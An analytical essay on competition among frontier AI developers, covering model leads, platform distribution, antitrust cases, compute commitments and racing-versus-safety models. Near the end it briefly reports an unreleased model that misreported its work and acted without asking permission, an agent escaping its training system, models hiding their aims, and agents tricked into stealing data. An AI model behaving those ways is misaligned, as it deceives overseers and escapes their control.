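Harder tests already show a wider gap. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of Artificial Analysis' index, and 12 points behind after the company changed the tests in October. About 60 percent of the new index uses private questions or answers, so developers can't train their models for it as easily. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was about where closed models had been in the spring. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even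 though Kimi K3 may have beaten it on their tests.

Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek are all Chinese, so three to seven months is also a reasonable estimate of how far China trails the American leaders. That estimate would be too high if a Chinese developer had a stronger closed model.

### Models that customers can't buy

Release dates can understate a lead, because developers often finish a model long before they sell it. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also estimate that if Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, about 114 days passed before it released Fable 5.

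The size of the hidden lead depends on how long both companies wait:

real lead = time between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose a follower releases a matching model 64 days after the leader. If the leader had waited 114 days to release its model and the follower waited only 14, the follower was 164 days behind. If both waited 114 days, the follower was 64 days behind, the same as the gap between the release dates. Chinese developers also wait some time before release. Artificial Analysis had already tested Kimi K3.1 Pro eight days before Moonshot published its weights.

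A lead can also look larger than it is when competitors have unreleased models. When Anthropic's Fable 5.2 came out, it was 8 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index. About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which reduced the gap to 3 points. OpenAI can't have trained that model in a week, so it must have been much closer to Anthropic than its public models suggested.

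Customers can't buy unreleased models, so release dates are the better guide to competition for sales. Unreleased models matter more for the compounding argument, because a developer can use them to speed up its own research. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic between August and October 2026 and saw test scores for unreleased models. Globaia reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up.

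Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly. METR also studied only one company, so its estimate can't show whether Anthropic is pulling ahead of OpenAI.

### Whether one firm could always be first

One firm can always be first even if its rivals catch up quickly, because they may match each of its models only after it has released a better one. Suppose the leader releases a better model every 60 days and its rivals take 90 days to match each one. The leader always has the best model, even though rivals match each one after 90 days. If the rivals took 50 days, they would draw level for the last 10 days before each release.

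Anthropic's recent releases came close to this second case. The company released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 about 70 days later. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 after 64 days, just before Fable 5.2 came out. Moonshot still didn't take first place, because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had already passed Fable 5.1.

A company that stayed permanently in the lead could keep charging a premium for its newest model while its older ones competed with cheap alternatives. It would have to improve its models as fast as rivals caught up, and enough customers would have to need the very best model. Such a company could take most of customers' spending without ever being more than a few months ahead.

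So far, no developer has stayed first, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have overtaken one another. Open-weight developers have mostly followed the leader. For one of the three to stay first permanently, the others would have to lose the ability to overtake it, for example because they could no longer afford enough computing power.

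## Whether control of devices, office software and clouds decides the outcome

A developer may not need the best model if people come across its assistant first. Google controls Android and sells Workspace, its package of email and office software. Microsoft sells Windows and Microsoft 365, Apple makes the iPhone, and Meta owns WhatsApp. OpenAI and Anthropic own nothing comparable, so they reach many of their customers through competitors' products.

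### How a platform owner can favour its own assistant

The simplest way to promote an assistant is to make it the default, the one that opens when someone holds down a button on their phone. Defaults mostly win over people with no strong preference, but there are many such people. Google's exclusive distribution agreements, mainly for search, were worth more than $26 billion a year, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*. In April 2025 a Google executive testified in court that the company was also paying Samsung every month to preinstall Gemini on phones.

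Bundling can lead customers to choose an assistant they like less, because the bundled one costs little extra. In January 2025 Google stopped selling Gemini as a $20 add-on to Workspace and included it in the standard business plan, whose price rose from $12 to $14 per user per month. Suppose a bank thinks ChatGPT is worth $25 a month per employee and Gemini $15, and each costs $20. The bank buys ChatGPT. Once Gemini comes with the bank's office software, ChatGPT adds only $10 of value for its $20, so the bank uses Gemini instead.

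Microsoft similarly added Copilot to its household plans and raised their prices. Australia's competition regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had hidden a cheaper plan without Copilot from 2.7 million customers. Most businesses have had to pay extra for the full version, typically $30 per user per month, and few have done so. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats, about 3 percent of its 450 million business seats. Giving the assistant away would reach far more people, but every answer uses computing power, which wasn't true of the web browsers that software companies bundled in the 1990s.

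A platform owner can also give its assistant better access to the customer's data. Copilot works directly inside Windows, Teams and Office, while rival assistants connect from outside and can usually read files but not change them, according to Fideres, a consultancy whose economists work on competition cases. An assistant with read-only access is less useful because it can find a contract but not correct it. Part of Fideres's evidence is Microsoft's own sales comparison of Copilot and Claude, so the gap may be narrower in practice.

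The most direct method is to keep rivals out. Amazon, which offers its own assistant, Rufus, has tried to stop an agent made by the AI search company Perplexity from shopping on its site. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) puts the purchase rate of Rufus users at nearly twice that of other Amazon shoppers. This may be because people who ask about a product are already closer to buying it, but Amazon still has an interest in having them ask Rufus rather than a rival's assistant.

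### Gemini inside Siri

Apple introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant, in June 2026. *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that models based on Gemini help run it. Google gains less from this than it might seem, because users see Apple's name and Apple processes their requests on the device or through its own Private Cloud Compute system. Google therefore probably gets little of the usage data that might improve its next model.

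Apple pays Google for its Gemini models, reportedly about $1 billion a year, whereas in search Google pays Apple. According to evidence from the US search trial, Google paid $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. When several developers have models that are good enough, a company that already has the customers can make those developers bid for the contract.

Apple also planned to let people choose among assistants. Shortly before the launch, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) reported that any AI company could make its chatbot available through Siri by supporting a new feature called Extensions. Until then, ChatGPT had been the only outside chatbot Siri could use. People would still encounter Siri first, but it would be harder for any one developer to buy the position of Siri's only outside chatbot.

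Apple has held Siri AI back from iPhones and iPads in the European Union. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms to let competitors work with their devices and software on equal terms. Apple objects in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that it would have to let any assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps. It offered to build an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which rivals could do these things more safely, and to phase it in over 18 months while Siri AI was already on sale. European regulators rejected this offer.

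The European Commission gives a different account. It replied that Apple had simply asked for a blanket exemption, which the law doesn't allow, according to MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026). Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the matter with the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, on June 30, but Siri AI stayed off European iPhones, according to Stanciuc's *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (2026). The two sides were still giving conflicting explanations in August, according to Lefebvre's *Siri AI en Europe* (2026).

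Apple's security worry is reasonable, since attackers have shown they can trick agents into stealing data. Apple's plan would also have given Siri a head start of up to 18 months over ChatGPT and Claude on the same phones. The law has prevented that head start so far, but it has also kept the new features from everyone.

### WhatsApp's ban on rival chatbots

Meta went further than Apple and shut competitors out of a service they were already using. Businesses connect to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business interface, and until January 2026 AI companies could use it to offer their assistants in ordinary WhatsApp chats. *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026) names ChatGPT, Perplexity and two smaller services, Luzia and Poke, as examples. Under a policy Meta introduced in October 2025, only Meta AI could stay.

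The European Commission opened an investigation in December. In March 2026 Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee, and in May it offered them a free month, according to Hancock, in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. Neither offer satisfied the Commission, which concluded that the fee had the same practical effect as the ban. On June 9 it ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its annual revenue.

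Meta said it would appeal. It objects that OpenAI and other very large companies will get for free a service that ordinary European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). That complaint is fair about OpenAI, but less fair about a startup like Luzia. In its full reasoning, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that the extra traffic justified keeping them out (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

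The Commission has found only that Meta broke competition law "at first sight", and its final decision could be different. This was only its second order this early in a case under rules that date from 2004, after one against the chip company Broadcom in 2019. The order expires in June 2029 at the latest.

Losing WhatsApp doesn't seem to have hurt ChatGPT much. OpenAI said before the ban that more than 50 million people had been using ChatGPT there, less than a twentieth of the monthly users it had by May 2026, and most of those 50 million could install the ChatGPT app instead. A small company that finds nearly all its users through WhatsApp would be hurt much more, so a ban like Meta's would protect the established assistants as well as Meta AI.

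### What the search rulings mean for Gemini

In August 2024 an American judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His remedies also cover Gemini. He observed that tens of millions of people were already asking chatbots for information they used to get from search engines, according to PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy*. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports that Google can't sign exclusive distribution contracts for the Gemini app, Search, Chrome or Google Assistant for six years. His final judgment of December 2025 also limits default deals to one year at a time.

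Google can therefore still pay Samsung to install Gemini, but not to leave ChatGPT out. Mehta's opinion also stopped Google from requiring phone manufacturers to install Gemini to get its app store or other apps. Google's lawyer later asked him to let the company bundle Gemini with YouTube and Maps. Mehta worried that this would give Google "leverage", according to TechYes, because few manufacturers could sell a phone without those two apps. These limits don't cover Google's own products, so it can put Gemini in Gmail and on its Pixel phones.

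Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) describes these limits as modest, and both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly ruling. The Justice Department and 38 state attorneys general want Google to sell Chrome and stop paying for defaults. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports the states' argument that, without a ban on payments, Google could use the profits of its illegal monopoly to buy future defaults. The court hadn't set a hearing date when the Justice Department filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on October 21.

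The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, argues in *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* that Gemini's growth is a sign that the remedies are too weak. But the growth can't show much about the remedies, because much of it came before Google's mid-2026 deadline for putting them in place. The group expects the hearing in early 2027.

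A forced sale looks unlikely whatever the appeals court decides about Gemini. American agencies have failed in all three attempts to break up a big technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, though trials of Amazon and Apple are still to come.

British regulators have concentrated on search. In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for the company. The decision covered AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above Google's search results, but left out the Gemini assistant. Fideres reports that the CMA imposed its first requirements in June 2026, partly to give publishers a fairer deal. The European Commission is investigating whether Google used its power in search to get publishers' content for AI Overviews without paying.

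### What preinstallation has achieved

Morning Consult's surveys are evidence that distribution doesn't decide this market, since Meta AI and Copilot didn't grow along with Gemini. Over about four months of early 2026, Meta AI's active use fell from roughly 26 to 22 percent of respondents, even though Meta had put it in front of everyone who opened Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. Copilot's use stayed flat. Awareness of Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for the AI features on its devices, fell from 39 to 35 percent. Pink concludes that preinstallation gets people to try an assistant but doesn't make them prefer it.

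The same survey also contains some evidence that distribution matters. Even after its decline, Meta AI had more than twice as many active users as Claude. Few people would call Meta AI twice as good, so much of the difference must come from its placement in Meta's apps, although that placement didn't keep its audience growing.

Pink also reports that Copilot had the lowest rate of turning awareness into use among the major brands, at about 36 percent. This finding is less reliable, because about 39 percent of respondents had heard of Claude and 9 percent actively used it, a rate of only 23 percent. Unless Pink's conversion rate defines use very differently from "active use", or Pink doesn't count Claude as a major brand, Copilot didn't have the lowest rate. A consumer survey is also weak evidence about Copilot at work, where an employer chooses the software.

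Gemini had Google's distribution, but the product was also improving. In September 2025 it reached the top of the iPhone download chart in the United States, shortly after Google released a popular image editor called Nano Banana. Those users chose to download it on a phone Google doesn't control. Anthropic has no phone or office suite in which to promote Claude, yet Sensor Tower found that Claude's share of American users had more than tripled. Distribution probably helps a good assistant much more than a mediocre one.

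Established companies have a stronger position in some kinds of business software. Menlo Ventures estimates that they receive 91 percent of spending on AI for IT departments, 88 percent for data science and 68 percent for human resources, and that these shares are rising. In coding, companies founded to sell AI receive 96 percent. An agent for human resources needs the employee records that an established company already holds, whereas a programmer can give any agent a folder of code. Menlo Ventures invests in new AI companies, so it has no reason to exaggerate the established companies' share.

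### When the supplier is also a competitor

OpenAI and Anthropic are platform owners too, because other companies build products on their models. When a model developer starts selling a similar product, it can refuse to supply those companies with its model, supply a worse version, or charge so much that they can't compete. Economists call this foreclosure.

Suppose a developer spends $3 to supply a unit of model usage and sells it to an independent code editor for $5. The editor has $1 of other costs and charges programmers $8, so the developer and the editor each earn $2. The developer's own coding agent also has $1 of other costs and sells for $8, so the developer earns $4 on each unit sold that way. If the developer cuts the editor off, it gains $2 for every unit that moves to its own agent and loses $2 for every unit that stays with the editor and runs on another developer's model. Cutting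 the editor off is profitable only if more than half of the usage moves, so an editor that can easily use several developers' models is fairly safe.

The developer can also squeeze the editor without refusing to supply it. If it lowers its agent's price to $6 and still charges $5 for the model, the editor, whose costs are $6, can't match that price and make a profit. The developer makes $2 on each unit it takes from the editor, as much as it earned by supplying the model. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped people from using flat-fee Claude subscriptions inside OpenCode and other independent coding tools. Heavy users of those tools then had to pay for Claude by the token, while Claude Code users could keep their flat fee. Anthropic may have had a good reason, since it sets flat fees by how much it expects people to use its own products, but the effect on a competing tool is the same.

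Menlo Ventures' figures for coding tools show how quickly the developers have overtaken their customers.

| Business spending on AI coding tools | A year earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own agents | about $1 billion | $24 billion |
| All other coding tools | about $3.4 billion | $10 billion |
| Developers' share | about 22% | 71% |

Menlo Ventures emphasises that the other companies' sales still grew 2.9-fold, which makes a general collapse of independent tools unlikely in the near future. But their share of the market fell from more than three quarters to less than a third, and they pay some of the remaining $10 billion to the developers whose models they use. The figures don't prove foreclosure, because programmers may have preferred Claude Code and Codex.

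The situation is similar outside programming. The largest markets for AI applications, excluding the developers' own products, are coding, general assistants ($9.5 billion) and healthcare ($3.7 billion). These are also the markets the developers are trying hardest to enter.

### How Anthropic cut off Windsurf

The best-known case of a developer restricting a competing customer involves Windsurf, a code editor that relied heavily on Claude. In spring 2025 news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was ending nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. The company had wanted to keep paying for them.

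Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for long-term customers. Windsurf bought as much capacity as it could from other companies that hosted Claude, let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts, and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount.

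OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Mohan and some of his staff, and Cognition, another AI company, bought the rest of the business. Windsurf regained access to Claude. Anthropic had evidently objected to Windsurf's future owner more than to Windsurf itself. It also kept supplying Cursor, a bigger competitor of Claude Code. The case is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to drive independent editors out of business.

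The Windsurf case is much better evidence that a developer can do serious damage at a few days' notice. Windsurf had other models to offer, but many of its users wanted Claude. The law would probably not have helped, because competition authorities rarely make a company supply a competitor unless the company dominates its market and the competitor has no real alternative. The Commission could act against Meta because it provisionally found WhatsApp dominant in consumer messaging, but in June 2025 Anthropic was one of several developers with good coding models.

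The threat also weakens the developer that makes it, because software companies that saw Windsurf lose its main supplier have good reason to keep a second one ready.

### Clouds that sell several developers' models

Cloud companies could in principle restrict service to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Anthropic did to Windsurf, but so far they have instead sold the two companies' models and invested in them. Amazon and Microsoft each sell both companies' models, and Google Cloud sells Claude alongside Gemini. Fideres puts Amazon's commitments at up to $33 billion in Anthropic and $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft, OpenAI's oldest big backer, took a stake in Anthropic under a November 2025 deal in which Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft.

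Cloud providers have a good commercial reason to offer models from competing developers. Amazon earns money whether a customer picks Claude or GPT-6 Astra, and if Amazon dropped Claude, the customer could move to Microsoft or Google and take its other business with it. Shutting out a developer would work only if one provider had customers who couldn't leave, or if all three shut out the same developer.

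Google's experience suggests that owning a cloud does little to help a company sell its own model. Google designs its own AI chips, runs one of the three biggest clouds and trains Gemini, a combination Fideres considers the most complete of any cloud company. Yet Menlo Ventures estimates that Google's share of businesses' API spending more than halved in a year. Google's customers could buy Claude without leaving its cloud, and many evidently did. Anthropic, the market leader, rents its computing power from Google and other companies.

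But a choice of models can hide dependence on a few suppliers. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that competing models may all rely on the same cloud, chip maker or distribution platform. He reviews other people's research and doesn't measure how often this happens, but the Amazon and Microsoft deals fit his description. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for developers to change clouds and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers.

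The chip shortage gives cloud owners a less visible way to favour their own models. Google could hold Claude back without removing it from its catalogue, by keeping more of its newest chips for Gemini and leaving Anthropic with slower service or less room to grow. Outsiders would struggle to tell this from ordinary planning. Anthropic limits the danger by running Claude on Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips. No single supplier could stop it from serving customers, though losing one during a shortage would still be very expensive.

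## Whether the developers are in an arms race

Firms can be in an arms race even if none of them wins the market, because they can spend as much fighting over market shares as over a monopoly. Whether they are in one depends on how much of their effort goes into responding to rivals and is offset by the rivals' own efforts.

### A race for shares

The economist Gordon Tullock published a simple model of such contests in 1980. Each firm decides how much to spend, and its share of a prize equals its share of everyone's spending. If a firm spends x, its rivals together spend R, and the prize is worth V, then:

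profit = V × x ÷ (x + R) − x

Suppose three equal firms compete for a prize of 100. Each does best by spending until one more dollar wins it one more dollar of the prize. That happens when each spends 22.2, for a total of 66.7. Each firm then gets a third of the prize, 33.3, and keeps 11.1 after its spending. No firm can keep more by changing its spending alone. One that raised its spending to 30 would get 40.3 but keep only 10.3, and one that cut it to 15 would keep 10.2.

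If all three spent half as much, each would still get a third of the prize and would keep 22.2, twice as much as before. But then any one could raise its spending to 24.9, take more than half of the prize and keep 28. So all three would like everyone to spend less, but none wants to cut its own spending first.

The arithmetic is the same if one firm takes the whole prize and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of spending. A race therefore requires only that each firm's expected winnings depend on how much it spends compared with its rivals, whether or not they share the prize.

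With n equal firms, each spends V × (n − 1) ÷ n².

| Firms | Each spends | All spend | Each keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 75 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

When a fourth firm joins, each existing firm cuts its budget, but total spending rises from 66.7 to 75. If SpaceXAI became a full competitor to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the race could become more wasteful even if the other three each spent less.

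The race also gets fiercer if the market tends to tip toward one winner. Suppose a firm that spends twice as much as a rival gets 2.8 times the rival's share, instead of twice. Three equal firms would then spend 33.3 each and use up the entire prize. But three firms with stable shares can still waste two thirds of the prize in a market that isn't winner-take-all.

Tullock's model explains waste better than escalation. If one of the three firms raised its spending from 22.2 to 40, another firm's best reply would be to cut its own to 16.7, because each dollar would now buy a smaller share. For all three budgets to rise together, there must be some other cause, such as a bigger prize. If all three firms expect the prize to double, they double their spending.

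### When spending makes the market bigger

The prize in the example is fixed, but AI spending also creates new business. A data centre can serve customers that nobody had capacity to serve before, and a better model can do work that older ones couldn't.

Suppose each dollar that the firms spend adds 50 cents to the prize. The three firms then spend 44.4 each, twice as much as when the prize was fixed, and the prize grows from 100 to 166.7. Customers get better models, but each firm gets 55.6 and keeps 11.1 after its spending, the same as before. Half of the 133.3 they spend together comes back to them as a bigger market, and the other half only offsets their rivals' spending.

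Even a developer with no rivals would spend heavily if each dollar added more than a dollar to the prize, so huge budgets are weak evidence of an arms race. The better test is how much of its budget a developer would still spend if its rivals stopped spending.

### What the companies have committed

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion, about 80 percent more than the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware gives for their 2025 spending. Only part of this money goes to frontier models, because much of it pays for data centres that the companies rent to other businesses, and Amazon's figure also covers warehouses.

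Anthropic's commitments are easier to connect to one developer, but their size took time to establish. Its first prospectus left the total blank. The figure in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) came from the same document that Mowshowitz read as showing roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's own total was $895.4 billion a week later and $900.9 billion by November 10.

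EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that about $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion to fall due before the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045, at about $30 billion a year. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing quickly to pay for the compute it has already ordered.

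Anthropic must pay three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Google is due $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Adding these sums to the clouds' capital spending would count some of the same data centres twice, once when Google builds them and again when Anthropic rents them. Google is also supplying a company that competes with its own Gemini models, which suggests that beating Anthropic is not its only goal.

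### Rivals or demand

Demand clearly explains a large part of Anthropic's spending. Rijo reports that its third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier. Anthropic also paid a premium for computing power at short notice that quarter, probably because it had customers waiting, though it could also have been hurrying to train a model.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that a developer with too little computing power could lose customers to its competitors, while one that ordered too much might be unable to pay. He also said that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning that growth would be higher in about nine out of ten of the futures it considers. This looks more like cautious forecasting than an attempt to outspend OpenAI at any price.

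His worry about losing customers is closer to racing. If Anthropic rents a data centre to serve customers who would otherwise have used OpenAI, it gains revenue but the industry gains nothing. When chips are scarce, though, OpenAI has little spare capacity, so more of the spending serves customers who would otherwise have gone without. If chips became plentiful, developers with long contracts would have a lot of capacity to fill and might have to take customers from one another.

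The case for an arms race is stronger in research, where a new model usually leads for only a few weeks before a rival matches it. Developers' own statements also support it. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over building the next AI. Altman and Brockman of OpenAI argue that developers need shared rules because cautious ones would otherwise fall behind. Both companies have something to gain from these claims, since Anthropic was selling shares and OpenAI wants its competitors to accept limits. Still, each has said in public that the right speed depends on how fast the others go, which is close to the definition of an arms race.

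The share of Anthropic's budget that is due to racing is a matter of judgment, because nobody can observe what the company would spend if OpenAI and Google stopped improving their products.

### A model of racing and safety

A race can lead developers to neglect safety as well as waste money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models teams that can get ahead by skipping safety precautions.

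Each of n teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

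Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the result is above 1, the team takes every precaution. With three teams, μ = 1.5 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, all three choose complete safety, because teams that dislike each other less have less reason to take risks.

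Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 1.5 and e = 1:

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 3 | 50% | 62.5% | 63% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 70% | 70% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

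Knowing more about the teams' abilities also makes the race more dangerous in this example. When everyone knows everyone's ability, the strongest team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead allows, dropping nearly all its precautions if the second team is right behind. Armstrong and colleagues found that it is always safest for teams to know nobody's ability, even their own. With low enmity, though, full knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own ability.

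AI developers know a lot about one another because they can test each other's products. In November OpenAI revealed more by publishing a measure of its models' progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceding that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". In the model, such openness would often be a mistake. But developers can't agree on limits, or check that others keep to them, without sharing some information. Armstrong and colleagues likewise warn that secrecy can hinder trust.

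The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model assumes a single race that ends for good when one team wins, which fits today's market badly because the lead among AI models has changed hands every few months. A developer that spends an extra month on safety may lose some sales, but it can compete again with its next release. The model would fit much better if automated research ever made a lead permanent.

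The model also leaves out customers, who may refuse to buy an unsafe product, and this makes the race look more dangerous than it is. The assumption that a disaster would be as bad for the winner as for anyone else makes the race look safer than it is. A real developer may hope that most of the damage from, say, a cyberattack using its AI would fall on other people, which gives it less reason to be careful.

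### The model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had or hadn't done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, which sometimes involved outside tools that might be unsafe.

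Zeff says major developers rarely cancel a release over safety. A developer under the full pressure described in Armstrong and colleagues' model would have released GPT-6.1 Astra. Cancelling it may also have hurt OpenAI's competitive position, because Anthropic took first place in October, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the release would have prevented that.

However, the same faults would have made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product, because few companies want an agent that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions. The case is good evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay of several weeks, but weaker evidence that it would hold back a model that customers loved and its safety staff considered dangerous.

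Earlier that month, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from the closed system where it was training. That decision is harder to explain commercially. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Safety work costs OpenAI money even when the company isn't pausing. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI uses 20 percent extra computing power for safety monitoring. Suppose one of the three firms in Tullock's contest needed 20 percent more money than its rivals to achieve the same result. With its budget still at 22.2, its share of the prize would fall from 33.3 to 29.4 percent, and its profit from 11.1 to 7.2. If all three did the same monitoring, each would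 again get a third of the prize. A precaution that costs a firm a third of its profit when it acts alone can therefore create almost no competitive disadvantage when all the firms take it.

### What Anthropic says about slowing down alone

In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow the development of frontier models only if the whole industry does.

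Anthropic takes this position while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also says that its models have become better at hiding their aims, so it may become less able to measure whether they are safe. According to Rijo, Anthropic added in the November 2 amendment that it might "imminently" reach the point at which its safety policy considers AI to have dramatically accelerated progress.

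Shareholder pressure can't easily explain why Anthropic keeps racing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its seven co-founders also control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder questions. They could slow down and keep their jobs, so their reluctance to do so is better evidence of competitive pressure than it would be at an ordinary company. Their reluctance could also come from a belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, a reason to race that has little to do with profit.

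### Proposals for a shared limit

OpenAI has sent mixed signals about speed. In early September, days after it launched GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Pachocki, published an essay arguing that developers hadn't solved safety well enough to keep expanding "at maximum speed for much longer". He wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce, according to Mink in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

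*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November Pachocki proposed measuring such a limit by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

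Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on November 30. They proposed that limits on AI's abilities relative to people's should loosen as safety methods improve, and that a developer should have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. As Constantin points out, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. But in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

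Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that a limit on perplexity would leave developers free to look for better ways to train models, and would push them to get more out of reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't measure. In this later stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good answers.

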